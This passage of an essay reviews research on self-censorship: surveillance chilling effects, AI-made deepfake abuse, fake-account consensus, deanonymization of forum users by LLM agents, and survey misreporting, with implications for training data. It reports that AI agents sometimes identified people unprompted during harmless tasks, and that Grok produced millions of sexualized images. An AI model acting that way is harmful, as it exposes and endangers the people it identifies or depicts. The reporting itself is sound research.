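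Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about online data collection and privacy. None of the lessons significantly changed the students' behaviour, and students who learned facts about data collection reported less of a chill over time. Stoycheff (2023), which tested website notices on 540 Americans, did find a chilling effect. A cookie notice, which signals data collection, and a content moderation notice both caused negative feelings, but only the cookie notice led to chilling effects. Knowing that companies collect data may matter less than seeing a sign that one is doing so now.

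### What people do instead of falling silent

Averages also hide the people under the most pressure, and counting refusals doesn't show how people reword their views. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All were journalists, opposition members, human rights defenders or others who tried to hold their governments to account, and all had experienced state surveillance or strongly suspected it.

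Many had changed how they spoke. One Ugandan criticised the government plainly on television until station owners, fearing for themselves, persuaded him to soften his tone. "Now I have to talk in parables," he said. An analyst who took his later broadcasts literally would record a milder opinion than the one he holds.

Others passed their views to someone better protected. A well-known Zimbabwean said about a third of what they tweeted came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to post it themselves. Those opinions reach the public record, but anyone counting accounts would attribute them all to one person.

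Surveillance also affected whom people talked to. Interviewees avoided contact with "politically charged" people online and suspected colleagues of informing on them. One activist had stopped organising large demonstrations and now held small ones with trusted friends. In the staff-meeting example, people who cannot find out what their colleagues think cannot know that enough others are ready to speak.

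These interviews do not measure how common such responses are. Murray and colleagues chose people because the state had watched them, or because they believed it had, and did not interview a comparison group. The similarity between the accounts from the two countries makes it less likely that they are isolated.

### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform?

The older legal theory explains chilling effects by deterrence. People know a rule, estimate the risk of punishment, and keep quiet if the risk is too high. Daymude and colleagues' model of dissent works this way. Penney thinks deterrence explains too little. He found no evidence that anyone had faced prosecution for reading Wikipedia, yet visits to its terrorism articles fell.

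Penney's alternative, which he calls a conformity theory, is that people who feel watched follow the norm around them, often without deciding to. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, gives the example of a bus stop where passengers line up although no rule requires it, and anyone who cuts in risks a scolding. Penney names four factors that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules or about who is collecting data, a threat aimed at the particular person, and the watcher's power. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he says that general awareness of mass surveillance has some effect, but that people hold back more when they have reason to think that they or their group are the target. The interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe fit this, but the interviewees were selected because they had been targets, so the interviews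 could hardly have shown the opposite.

Deterrence can produce silence or a retreat to a safe position, whereas Penney expects mostly conforming statements. Page views cannot show which is right, because they record only whether someone visited an article. The Kazakhstan survey is more informative. If its reminder had mainly made people conform, one answer to each question should have gained what the other lost. Instead, both answers became less common on protests and sanctions, and the share calling the war "justified" rose by less than a point. That looks much more like silence than conformity. But some people may have switched sides in each direction without changing the totals, and the survey had a button for declining to answer, which made silence easier than it would be for the teacher when a colleague asks about the mine over lunch.

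Penney also argues that evolution has made people "wired to be chilled", because ancestors who broke with the group under threat were less likely to survive. None of the experiments here tests that claim, and the rest of his theory does not depend on it.

### Why the true effect could be larger or smaller

An experiment that reminds people of surveillance measures only the effect of the reminder. The control group lives under the same surveillance and may have adapted to it years ago, so any fear that affects both groups equally cancels out when a researcher compares them. In Kazakhstan, about 30% of the control group declined to answer the sensitive questions. Some had no opinion and some were afraid, but the experiment cannot separate the two, so surveillance could account for far more than 3.3 points of the silence.

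The settings were also safer than ordinary life. In follow-up discussions with 33 of the Swiss participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. No reminder singled out a participant by name, as a police visit or an angry employer would.

However, participants answered within minutes of reading about surveillance. Preibusch's results suggest that such reactions can fade, so answers given this soon after a reminder may overstate the effect on a normal day.

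Surveys that ask people directly whether they censor themselves usually give bigger numbers. In one by Latzer and colleagues (2020), which Festic and colleagues also summarise, between 20% and 45% of 1,202 Swiss internet users reported a chilling effect, depending on the activity. Such answers may overstate the effect of surveillance. A person who rarely posts because she is busy or shy might blame surveillance when a questionnaire suggests it, and someone who held back once last year can truthfully say yes. Respondents also have to guess what they would have written if nobody had been watching. Penney notes a large body of research in which people say they worry about privacy and then behave online as if they did not. Surveys can also understate the effect, because frightened people may not admit their fear to an interviewer and people who conform without noticing cannot report it.

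The sizes below are in different units, so they do not form a ranking.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penney | Before and after June 2013 | Views of 48 Wikipedia articles | Sudden drop of 25–30%; about 15% for all English Wikipedia |
| Marthews and Tucker | Before and after June 2013 | Google searches for sensitive terms | Fall of about 5% |
| Festic and colleagues | 19 randomised prompts for each of 827 people | Comfort with sharing an opinion | −0.17 on a five-point scale |
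| Karpa | Randomised reminder, 5,025 people | Refusal to answer sensitive questions | +3.3 points; +6.1 among followers of foreign media, +0.9 among others |
| Maaß and colleagues | Before and after a German speech law | Facebook comments | Slightly more deletions; no other sign of self-censorship |
| Mak and colleagues | Two surveys of 504 people in Hong Kong | Reported political expression | No direct effect |
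| Stubenvoll and Binder | Randomised lessons, 500 students | Online behaviour | No significant effect |
| Latzer and colleagues | Survey of 1,202 people | Self-reported chilling effects | 20–45%, depending on the activity |
| Murray and colleagues | 44 interviews | Changes in speech, contacts and organising | No estimate of size |

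## What do harassment and cheap fabrication add?

People who feel watched worry about what the watcher might do, whereas harassers have already acted, and they don't need a government's power or even a real name. If the teacher posts that the mine should close, a stranger who resents her could now use AI to make a sexual image of her, or a recording in which she appears to insult her pupils. He could also use it to run dozens of accounts that abuse her or pretend to be neighbours who disagree and, if she posts anonymously, to try to identify her.

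Researchers have documented most of these threats fairly well. They know much less about how many people say less because of them.

### Fabricated sexual images

For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 sitting members of the European Union's 27 national parliaments on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity images and similar material. The July 2026 search found 138 women and nine men whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, about one woman in 14 and fewer than one man in 400. After adjustment for age, seniority, political leaning and national law, women's odds of being included were 33 times men's. A check with 100 invented names produced only seven matches, all for names that happened to belong to real adult performers, so the sites seem to target particular politicians.

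In Shultz's count, "associated with" also covers pages that put a politician's biography next to a link to an app for undressing people in photographs, and search records for pages that no longer existed. Eight of the nine men appeared only in such search records, so fewer than 147 politicians had a viewable deepfake.

A woman can't avoid this abuse by softening her opinions, because, as Shultz notes, one official portrait is enough material for it. Ministers and party leaders had higher predicted exposure than other women, so the risk rises with prominence, whereas in the models of dissent described earlier it depends on what a person says. The safest response is to be less visible, perhaps by not standing for office. If attackers target women regardless of their politics, the public record loses women's voices, but the balance of opinion shifts only on questions where women and men disagree.

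Some attackers choose their targets for their opinions. *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'* (Delaney, 2026) describes the harassment of Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist whose organisation campaigned against video games with rape themes. Strangers sent her fabricated pornography and AI-generated images of her own torture and murder, and someone published her home address. If such attacks silence people, they directly skew the record against the view the victims share.

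Ordinary people are also targets. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Nicola Henry of RMIT University led the study, which appeared in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. Seven per cent of respondents said that since they turned 18, someone had used AI to make or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one.

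Men reported this abuse more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), the reverse of the pattern among parliamentarians. The two studies measure different things, because a survey can capture threats in private messages, which a search of public websites can't find, but not images that the victim has never seen. Women in the survey reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

Almost 87% of the victims reported some effect on their lives, such as on their health, relationships, work or finances. Neither this study nor Shultz's audit measured effects on speech, so we can't tell from them whether the victims went on to express fewer opinions.

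Sexualised images of people are easy to make with AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced about 3 million of them in 11 days. A target may withdraw even if the person who made the image didn't want to silence anyone. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* covers research by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues in which many perpetrators said they had meant it as a joke.

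### Invented quotations and recordings

People have always been able to make up quotations, but AI can also fake the speaker's voice and face. In 2024, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, concluded that a recording of a high-school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks was an AI fake and charged the school's athletic director. By then the recording had spread widely and the principal had received threats.

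A case like this shows that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how other teachers reacted. They might post less, to leave less of their voice online to copy. Or they might conclude that staying quiet wouldn't protect them, because the words in a fake don't have to resemble anything the victim has said.

Fabrication could even make speaking safer. Suppose a colleague secretly records the teacher criticising the mine in the staff room. Once people know that recordings can be faked, the teacher can claim that this one is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit that liars get from such doubts the "liar's dividend". In survey experiments with American adults, Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support when the scandal was reported in text but little when it was shown on video.

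Those experiments tested whether politicians can escape blame, but people who can escape blame will not necessarily speak more freely. Deniability is no use to someone who wants her name on what she says. It does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. And if the teacher denies the recording, the public record gets worse, because her real opinion now looks like a forgery and she appears to believe what she said in her denial.

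### Abuse and withdrawal

The largest body of evidence on silence after abuse comes from surveys of women in public life. UNESCO published the first in 2021, based on women journalists' answers from 2020. UN Women commissioned a second, which ran from August to November 2025 and also included human rights defenders, activists and writers. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of 641 women from 119 countries. Of these women, 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% did so at work because of online violence, which the survey defines as including threats, harassment and the publication of private details. The share for social media was 50% among writers and other public communicators, 45% among journalists and 43% among human rights defenders and activists.

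Among journalists, the figure had been 30% in 2020. In a statistical test, the rise was very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test is designed for random samples, and these were not random. The organisers distributed the survey through professional networks, asked people to pass it on, and invited participants from 2020 to take part again. The analysis also included only the 874 people, out of 1,588, who answered all the key questions, and women badly affected by abuse may have been more willing to finish. Posetti and colleagues say the results are "not generalizable".

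The survey also relied on women's own accounts of why they held back. Wikipedia allows a check on behaviour, since it records every edit and every message that editors leave on each other's personal talk pages. Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023), in *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, analysed all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages. They used software to identify the toxic ones, then compared editors who had received a toxic comment with equally active editors who had received an ordinary one:

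Δ = (days active after − days active before, toxic) − (days active after − days active before, ordinary)

Each period lasted 100 days. On English Wikipedia, Δ averaged −1.2 days across 36,332 editors who received a toxic comment. Estimates for the other languages ranged from −0.3 in Italian to −1.9 in French, although the software's toxicity threshold may not be equivalent across languages.

The average loss of about one day includes both editors who carried on as before and editors who left for good. Newcomers were especially vulnerable. Their chances of continuing were 1.8 times lower if they received a toxic comment after their first or second edit. About 53% of new editors on English Wikipedia make a second edit, and a 1.8-fold drop would reduce that to about 29%.

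The toxic comments may not have caused all of this. An editor in a bitter dispute over an article is more likely to be insulted and to give up, even without the insult. Someone who vandalises a page may get an angry message but would probably have left anyway. Smirnov and colleagues changed "reduce" in the title of their preprint to "are associated with reduced" for publication. But in an earlier survey, 5% of the editors who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing because of it, so some of the effect is probably real.

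Wikipedia is a common source of pretraining text, so when an editor leaves, future training data loses what she would have written. But the study did not cover what the departing editors believed or wrote about, so it can't show whether their absence biases the content. Their absence would bias it if abusers mainly targeted people who write about particular subjects or from a particular point of view.

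The data end in 2021 and 2022, before cheap AI-written text was widely available. To estimate what heavier abuse might do, Smirnov and colleagues simulated a cohort of editors. After *N* edits, each one leaves with probability

T × P_toxic(N) + (1 − T) × P_ordinary(N)

where *T* is the level of toxicity, from 0 to 1, and the two *P*s are the rates at which real editors left after toxic and ordinary edits. ("Toxic" here means that a toxic comment followed the edit.) At the highest level, almost nobody from the cohort remained in the long run. An attack aimed only at newcomers, with a toxic comment after each of their first two edits, also reduced the number of active editors considerably.

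Software could now write a hostile message to every newcomer at little cost, which makes the second simulation more relevant than it was in 2023. But its result assumes that toxic comments cause all of the extra departures, and that a message hurts as much when everyone gets one. Editors might learn to ignore insults that obviously come from a machine, and Wikipedia could block those insults automatically.

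### False consensus

Fake accounts can also discourage people without harassing them, by making their opinion look rare. In the town where 20 of the mine's 40 opponents stay silent, the forum has 60 posts for the mine and 20 against. The teacher speaks if she expects more than 20% of the town to oppose the mine openly. If she judges by the forum, where opponents make up 25%, she posts. Then someone uses fake accounts to add 40 posts supporting the mine. Opponents now seem to make up only 17%, so she deletes her post. Suppose seven other opponents do the same.

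| Stage | For the mine | Against | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fake accounts | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 40 fake accounts join | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 8 opponents withdraw | 100 | 12 | 89% |
| A developer removes every fake | 60 | 12 | 83% |

True support is 60%. A developer who later removes every fake post from the forum still gets 83%, the same figure as when the fakes had just arrived, because this does not bring back the missing sincere posts. Filtering out machine-written text, which developers have other reasons to do, would repair only part of the damage.

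In January 2026 the journal *Science* published a warning by Daniel Schroeder and colleagues about "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other and imitate a grassroots majority. The warning is based on what the technology makes possible, not on measurements of whether anyone has kept quiet because of a swarm.

The eight withdrawals in the example are invented, and the true number could well be smaller. The pooled research on the spiral of silence found only a weak link between perceived support and willingness to speak. The link was strongest among family, friends and neighbours, who are harder to impersonate than strangers on a national platform. Impersonation may be easier, though, on a town forum where people rarely check identities.

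### Unmasking anonymous writers

Anonymous accounts let people publish views they don't express under their own names. These accounts are therefore one of the main ways private preferences reach training text, and AI has made them less safe.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had linked their accounts to their real names. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a description of each user based on their posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have followed the same clues but might have needed hours for each person, and few people would pay for that to expose a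 teacher who complains about a mine.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who publish their names have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. Linking accounts across different film communities on Reddit was much harder. When the researchers required 99% of the matches to be right, their system found only 2.8% of the true matches.

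A newer test has a similar gap between easy and realistic cases. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The best AI models identified 47% to 48% of these people. But when Wen and Li tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and released, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of names to check against.

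Careful writers can't rely on removing names to stay anonymous. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had previously identified, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of them. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that AI agents occasionally worked out who someone was during a harmless task, without being asked to. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), an attack on anonymised chatbot conversations linked at least one to its author for 50–75% of the users in one collection, but for only about 10% in another. The attack used a setting that accepts 10% of false matches.

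Mistaken identifications could frighten people too. About one in ten of the names the Hacker News agent gave was wrong, and someone who receives abuse for a post she didn't write may become more cautious about what she posts.

Self-censorship depends on what people believe, as it did for Blair and colleagues' survey respondents. A writer who has never heard of these tools may keep posting, while another may read an alarming headline and delete an untraceable account. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines the reaction to one viral post about AI tools that gather scattered facts about students. It finds concern but cautions that a single case is not representative.

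In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied how people might react to software that shows their risk of being identified, by estimating how many people match the details in a post. "A woman in the United States" fits about 170 million people, and adding that she plays tennis cuts this to about 11 million. The researchers showed 44 Reddit users unfinished comic strips in which a character sees such an estimate before posting, and asked them what would happen next.

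Most participants imagined the character making moderate edits that kept the point of the post. In 79 of 132 responses, the character avoided being identified. Others imagined the character becoming anxious or self-censoring. Krsek and colleagues recommend designs that do not scare people into unnecessary silence. The participants were describing fictional characters, and real users might ignore the warning or give up on the post.

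If people do respond by editing what they write, the damage to the record is harder to notice than if they said nothing. The teacher might keep her opinion but leave out that she teaches in a mining town. A model trained on her post would learn that somebody wants the mine closed, but not that its opponents include people who live beside it.

### How much of the silence comes from AI?

These studies measure how common some kinds of abuse using AI are, what unmasking tools can do, and how people withdraw after abuse in general. None of them measures how much silence AI has caused, so an AI-specific chilling effect is an inference.

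Abuse was already widespread before generative AI. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the UN Women survey, found that 75% of women journalists had experienced online violence through their work, compared with 73% in 2020, a difference that chance could explain. Older methods can also drive people offline. Tech Times UK's *'I Felt Violated and Unsafe'* (2026) describes a British woman who has moved more of her life offline since her genuine private photographs were stolen by hackers and posted online.

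The journalists' answers give a rough upper limit on AI's direct role in their self-censorship. About 61 of them (19% of the 314 who answered the question) said that, to the best of their knowledge, some of the abuse they had experienced involved AI. About 159 censored themselves on social media. Even if all 61 were in that group, they would make up only 38% of it. The limit could be too low, because a woman may not recognise machine-written abuse, or may censor herself after seeing a colleague abused.

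We can learn almost nothing from the same numbers about why self-censorship has risen since 2020. An increase from 30% to 45% is about 54 more journalists in the 2025 sample. That is fewer than the 61 who reported AI-assisted abuse, so such abuse could account for all of the increase or none of it. The increase could also come from online violence spreading offline, since the share of women journalists who linked offline attacks or harassment to online violence rose from 20% to 42% over the same period. It would help to compare self-censorship among women whose abusers used AI with self-censorship among women who suffered equally severe abuse without it, but neither report does this.

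Some targets fight back. Women journalists were twice as likely to report online violence to the police in 2025 as in 2020 (22% against 11%), and more of them took legal action. Roper has since spoken publicly about the attacks on her, so in her case the abuse led to more speech on the subject. But journalists can interview only victims who are willing to talk, so those who fell silent after similar attacks are much less likely to appear in the news.

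## How far do stated opinions differ from private ones?

In American surveys, about half of adults say they worry about expressing their political views or feel less free to do so than they once did. But when researchers compare people's answers to a direct question with answers given under stronger privacy protection, the two usually differ by less than 10 percentage points. Either many people exaggerate their caution, or they are hiding their views from someone other than the pollster.

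### How many people say they hold back

The longest American survey series on self-censorship began in 1954, during the anti-communist Red Scare, when the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked people whether they felt as free to speak their minds as they used to. *Reluctance to Speak Your Mind* (Gibson, 2025) reports that 13% felt less free. The share was 46% in the 2020 survey used in Gibson and Sutherland's *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*.

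Stouffer's question asks respondents to compare how free they feel now with how free they felt in the past. Someone who has always kept quiet can truthfully say that she feels as free as ever, while a man who still says whatever he likes but now gets angry replies may say that he feels less free.

A more specific survey from 2022 asked "How worried are you about expressing your political views to" each of five audiences, and Gibson counted everyone who was worried to any degree. The share was 45% for immediate family and 49% for close friends, and it was highest for speaking publicly in the community. Only 23.5% of people felt free to express their views to all five audiences, while 27.4% were reluctant with all five. The remaining half worried about only some audiences. In 1987, when the wording was slightly different, 72% felt free with all five.

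The figures vary with the question asked. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 813 people for the Freedom Forum, a free-speech organisation. FIRE's *Commitment to democracy doesn’t end at the ballot box* describes another survey by the think tank Populace.

| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They feel less free to speak their mind than they used to (2020) | 46% | Gibson and Sutherland |
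| They worry about expressing political views to close friends (2022) | 49% | Gibson |
| They are afraid to speak freely (2025) | 65% | Calvert |
| They are afraid to post controversial thoughts online, for fear of government punishment or retaliation (2025) | 27% | Calvert |
| They cannot speak honestly on hot-button topics | 58% | FIRE |
| They censor themselves for fear of offending others | 61% | FIRE |

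The lowest figure is for the fear that the government will punish someone for a post. When people explained the more general fear, they most often mentioned violence (42%) and tension with family and friends (37%).

All these numbers describe how people feel, and we can't tell from them whether a person hid an opinion, or which one. *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, also warns that people interpret "free to speak your mind" differently.

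The numbers also don't show that the public record leans to one side, since both sides may hold back equally. In the 2022 data, Gibson found no connection between self-censorship and party, and little difference between liberals and conservatives, although conservatives had censored themselves more in the 2020 data.

The clearer differences in 2022 were by race, age and education, with white, younger and more educated people more reluctant to speak. According to WashU's *Free speech?*, in the 2020 data 27% of people without a high-school diploma censored themselves, compared with 45% of those with at least some college education. Self-censorship is therefore more likely to distort the record on questions that divide people by race, age or schooling than on questions that divide them only by party.

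### What people hide from a pollster

Blair and colleagues estimated how much people misreport by comparing direct questions with list experiments, in which respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without revealing which ones. They collected 264 such comparisons, all on subjects where the original researchers expected misreporting. They calculated sensitivity bias by subtracting the list experiment's estimate from the direct one.

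| Subject | Expected error | Experiments | Average bias in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Under-reporting | 19 | −8 (−13 to −4) |
| Voter turnout | Over-reporting | 10 | +7 (−1 to +14) |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | 9 | +4 (−2 to +9) |
| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | 12 | −1 (−7 to +4) |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Under-reporting | 16 | −1 (−8 to +6) |
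| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Over-reporting | 5 | −2 (−19 to +14) |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Under-reporting | 13 | −8 (−16 to 0) |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over-reporting | 21 | +14 (+7 to +21) |
| All subjects | Under-reporting | 196 | −4 (−5 to −2) |
| All subjects | Over-reporting | 68 | +12 (+8 to +15) |

(These figures come from the article's summary table. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten numbers in the article's text that did not match it.)

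Blair and colleagues were surprised to find that, on average, people reported about as much prejudice to an interviewer as they did in list experiments, which hide each person's answer. People may have been honest in both cases, or the lists may not have made them feel safe enough to admit more.

People misreport more about authoritarian regimes. Where researchers expected people to overstate their support, direct questions overestimated it by 14 points on average. This fits the four conditions for sensitivity bias, since the government is an audience with a known preference and the power to imprison its critics. The bias varies widely between settings. Blair and colleagues estimate from their model that 95% of the true biases in such studies lie between −14 and +42 points.

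The article's main finding is that biases are typically smaller than 10 points. This describes under-reporting, which averages 4 points, better than over-reporting, which averages 12.

A small bias can also conceal a high hiding rate, which is the share of people holding a view who do not express it. If nobody falsely claims the view, then

under-reporting = share who hold the view × hiding rate

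Suppose a survey understates a view by 4 points. If half the population holds that view, 8% of those people are denying it. If only a tenth holds it, 40% are. A survey with a 4-point error therefore measures common opinions well but misses much of the support for rare ones.

List experiments are imprecise too. Blair and colleagues describe them as about 14 times noisier than direct questions, and 98 of the 264 were so small that asking people directly would probably have come closer to the truth. They say that in most cases the evidence rules out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points. Their results are compatible with a real bias of 5 points on religious prejudice, for example.

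The estimates also leave out people who declined to answer. Where many people decline, as in Karpa's survey in Kazakhstan, the estimates could miss much of the opposition.

### Why people deny crimes more than opinions

Researchers can measure concealment more directly when they have a record of what each person did. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of this kind and concludes that misreporting can be severe. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. In some studies of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating in experiments, fewer than half of those responsible admitted it.

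The errors were mostly in one direction. Many tax evaders denied evasion, but few honest taxpayers claimed to have evaded. Careless or confused respondents would have made both kinds of error, so the pattern suggests deliberate concealment or self-deception.

The 85% figure looks far worse than any estimate in Blair and colleagues' table, partly because the units differ. It is the share of people who broke the law and hid it, whereas their estimates are percentage points of everyone surveyed. If 20% of businesses evade tax and 85% of those deny it, a survey understates evasion by 17 percentage points. If only 5% evade and the same share deny it, the survey understates evasion by about 4 points.

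Even after this conversion, there are good reasons to expect people to hide crimes more than opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues name three motives for misreporting: material costs such as a fine, the judgement of other people, and the wish to think well of oneself. A tax evader may have all three. An American with an unpopular view on immigration faces no fine for holding it. She probably thinks she is right, so admitting her view doesn't hurt her opinion of herself. In an anonymous survey, she also has less reason to fear what others will think.

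Misreporting seems to depend on how much risk or shame an honest answer carries, rather than on whether the question is about an act or an opinion. Blair and colleagues found the largest biases for opinions that can lead to prison under an authoritarian government. Some acts carry little risk or shame, and Bursztyn and colleagues found only small errors when people reported their education.

Their method does not work for opinions, because no official file records what the teacher privately thinks of the mine. Researchers who study opinions have to compare what people say in different settings.

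### The same questions in public and in private

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) compared the stated and private opinions of students at two liberal University of California campuses. The students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery, and on harmless ones.

Braghieri (2021) describes the first wave in a working paper with the same title. Half the students read that their answers would be completely anonymous. The other half read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that they did not need to give their names because the laboratory already had them. (In fact, the other students saw only participant numbers.)

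Students who expected an audience gave answers about half a point closer to the view their campus considered acceptable. This shift was 0.24 standard deviations, or about a quarter of the gap between the private views of liberals and everyone else. Their answers on the harmless subjects did not change significantly. When Braghieri pooled all three waves, with 1,699 students, the shift was about half as large.

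In the first wave, the shift came mainly from moderates and conservatives, so the gap between them and liberals was a third smaller in public than in private. Anyone who took the public answers literally would have underestimated how much the students disagreed.

A uniform shift would be fairly harmless, because a reader who knew that every student had added half a point could subtract it. But suppose one student privately rates a statement 8 and says so, while another privately rates it 5 and says 8 because classmates will see the answer. A reader can't tell the two students apart, even if she knows the average shift exactly.

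To measure this loss, Braghieri calculated how much the students' answers revealed about other facts, such as their political identification and how much they gave to a related charity. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, Orlando's article from Braghieri's university about the published study, reports that public answers were 30% to 50% less informative than private ones. Public answers therefore revealed much less about individuals, even though the average answer changed only modestly.

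Braghieri also asked a separate group of students to predict their peers' private answers from the public ones. These students tended to take the public answers as sincere unless the researchers drew their attention to social pressure.

In the experiment's public setting, no student had to defend an answer to someone who disagreed, or wonder whether an employer would read it years later, so the gap could be larger in real posts. It could also be smaller, because people choose what to post about and may avoid subjects on which they would have to pretend. The results also come from students at two universities where one side's views were clearly more acceptable.

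Wang and colleagues asked people about their real social media use. On average, the Americans in their survey agreed that their public opinions differed from their private ones and that they felt inclined to conform. One had posted "more mild versions of my opinion" about Palestine for fear of being called antisemitic. But in answers to an open question, 171 of the 390 said either that their public and private opinions did not differ or that they did not post.

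About 29% of the users said they exaggerated their opinions. Conformity explains some of this too. One interviewee had no strong opinion on the Black Lives Matter movement but posted strong support for it because his friends expected him to. Social pressure can therefore make opinions in the record look stronger than people's private ones, as well as milder.

The survey also suggests that people hold back on some subjects and not others. Each participant considered six topics, including politics, religion and technology, and they were willing to post about the topic in at least 1,627 of 2,170 usable answers. They were generally least willing to give their true opinion on the topics they saw as most divisive.

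Wang and colleagues measured how far people softened or strengthened a view, and deliberately left out cases where someone posted the opposite of what they believed. The survey therefore can't show how often people do this, as the teacher does when she praises the mine.

### When errors cancel out

A survey can get the average right even when many people misreport, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the town has two neighbourhoods of equal size, one where most families work at the mine and one where most fish the river. In each, half the residents privately want the mine open. Mining families expect their neighbours to support it, so some opponents there claim to be supporters. In the fishing neighbourhood, some supporters claim to be opponents.

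| | Privately want the mine open | Say they want it open | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining neighbourhood | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Fishing neighbourhood | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Whole town | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Difference between neighbourhoods | 0 | 20 points | 20 points |

At least one resident in ten has given a false answer and the 20-point divide between the neighbourhoods is false, yet the figure for the whole town is exactly right. A developer who wanted an AI system to represent both neighbourhoods fairly would not find the mistake by checking the system's estimate for the town.

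Pressure made a real divide among students on the Californian campuses look smaller than it was, because students of all political views faced the same norm. In the town, where each neighbourhood has its own norm, pressure makes the neighbourhoods look divided when they actually agree.

Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, used simulated data to study what happens when groups misreport their opinions in opposite directions. In their example, a Democrat who believes Donald Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election may not want to say so, while a Republican who doubts it may feel pressure to agree. In the simulations, opposite biases pulled the overall estimate of misreporting towards zero, which could lead researchers to conclude that nobody was hiding their views.

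They also found that the distortion grew as the groups became more unequal in size. If mining families made up three-quarters of the town, the survey would put support at 55% instead of 50%. The larger group's error would outweigh the smaller group's, but the 5-point difference would still be smaller than the error within either group.

It is unclear how often this happens. Several list experiments have found different biases in different groups, but Hatz and Randahl say that none of the differences is large enough to show, by the usual statistical standards, that the biases run in opposite directions. They suspect that some researchers who get such a result assume the experiment has failed and never publish it.

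The average bias for prejudice may be so close to zero partly because opposite errors cancel out. Blair and colleagues note that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. One 1994 study in their collection found that people under-reported prejudice by about 10 points on policy questions but over-reported it by about 10 points on questions about matters such as interracial dating, so the two errors average to about zero.

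### How both findings can be true

Self-censorship can be widespread and surveys still fairly accurate if people hold back only on a few subjects and in front of particular audiences. In the earlier example of a town of 100 adults, 60 want the mine open and 20 of the 40 opponents stay silent on the forum. Suppose 46 adults, including those 20, say they feel less free to speak than they used to. Some of the other 26 are thinking of religion at family dinners or politics at work. When a pollster promises confidentiality, 18 of the 20 silent opponents tell the truth and two claim to support the mine.

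The survey then finds 62% support, an error of 2 points, while the forum shows 75%, an error of 15. A researcher who compared the survey with a perfect list experiment would correctly find almost no bias in the survey. But the comparison would not measure the forum's bias, because the survey and the list experiment both remove the audience that the 20 opponents were avoiding.

The town's figures are invented, but the studies have the same structure. Blair and colleagues compared answers given to a pollster with answers concealed by a list, whereas Braghieri compared answers that classmates might see with answers they would not. A small gap in the first comparison does not imply a small gap in the second. For ordinary political opinions in a democracy, an anonymous survey is therefore probably a better guide to private views than public posts.

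Gibson's figures complicate this explanation, which requires people to worry about some audiences and not others. About half of Americans fit that pattern across the five audiences, but more than a quarter were reluctant to speak in front of all five, including their own families. People that cautious may not trust a pollster either. If they refuse to take part or give a safe answer, a survey will miss many of the views that are also missing from public posts. However, Gibson counted even slight worry, so the figures may include many people who still say what they think.

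None of these studies compared the same people's private answers with their public posts on the same subject. To test the difference directly, researchers could ask people in confidence what they think about something like the mine and, with their permission, compare their answers with what they had written about it online.

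## Does the distortion in public text reach the models trained on it?

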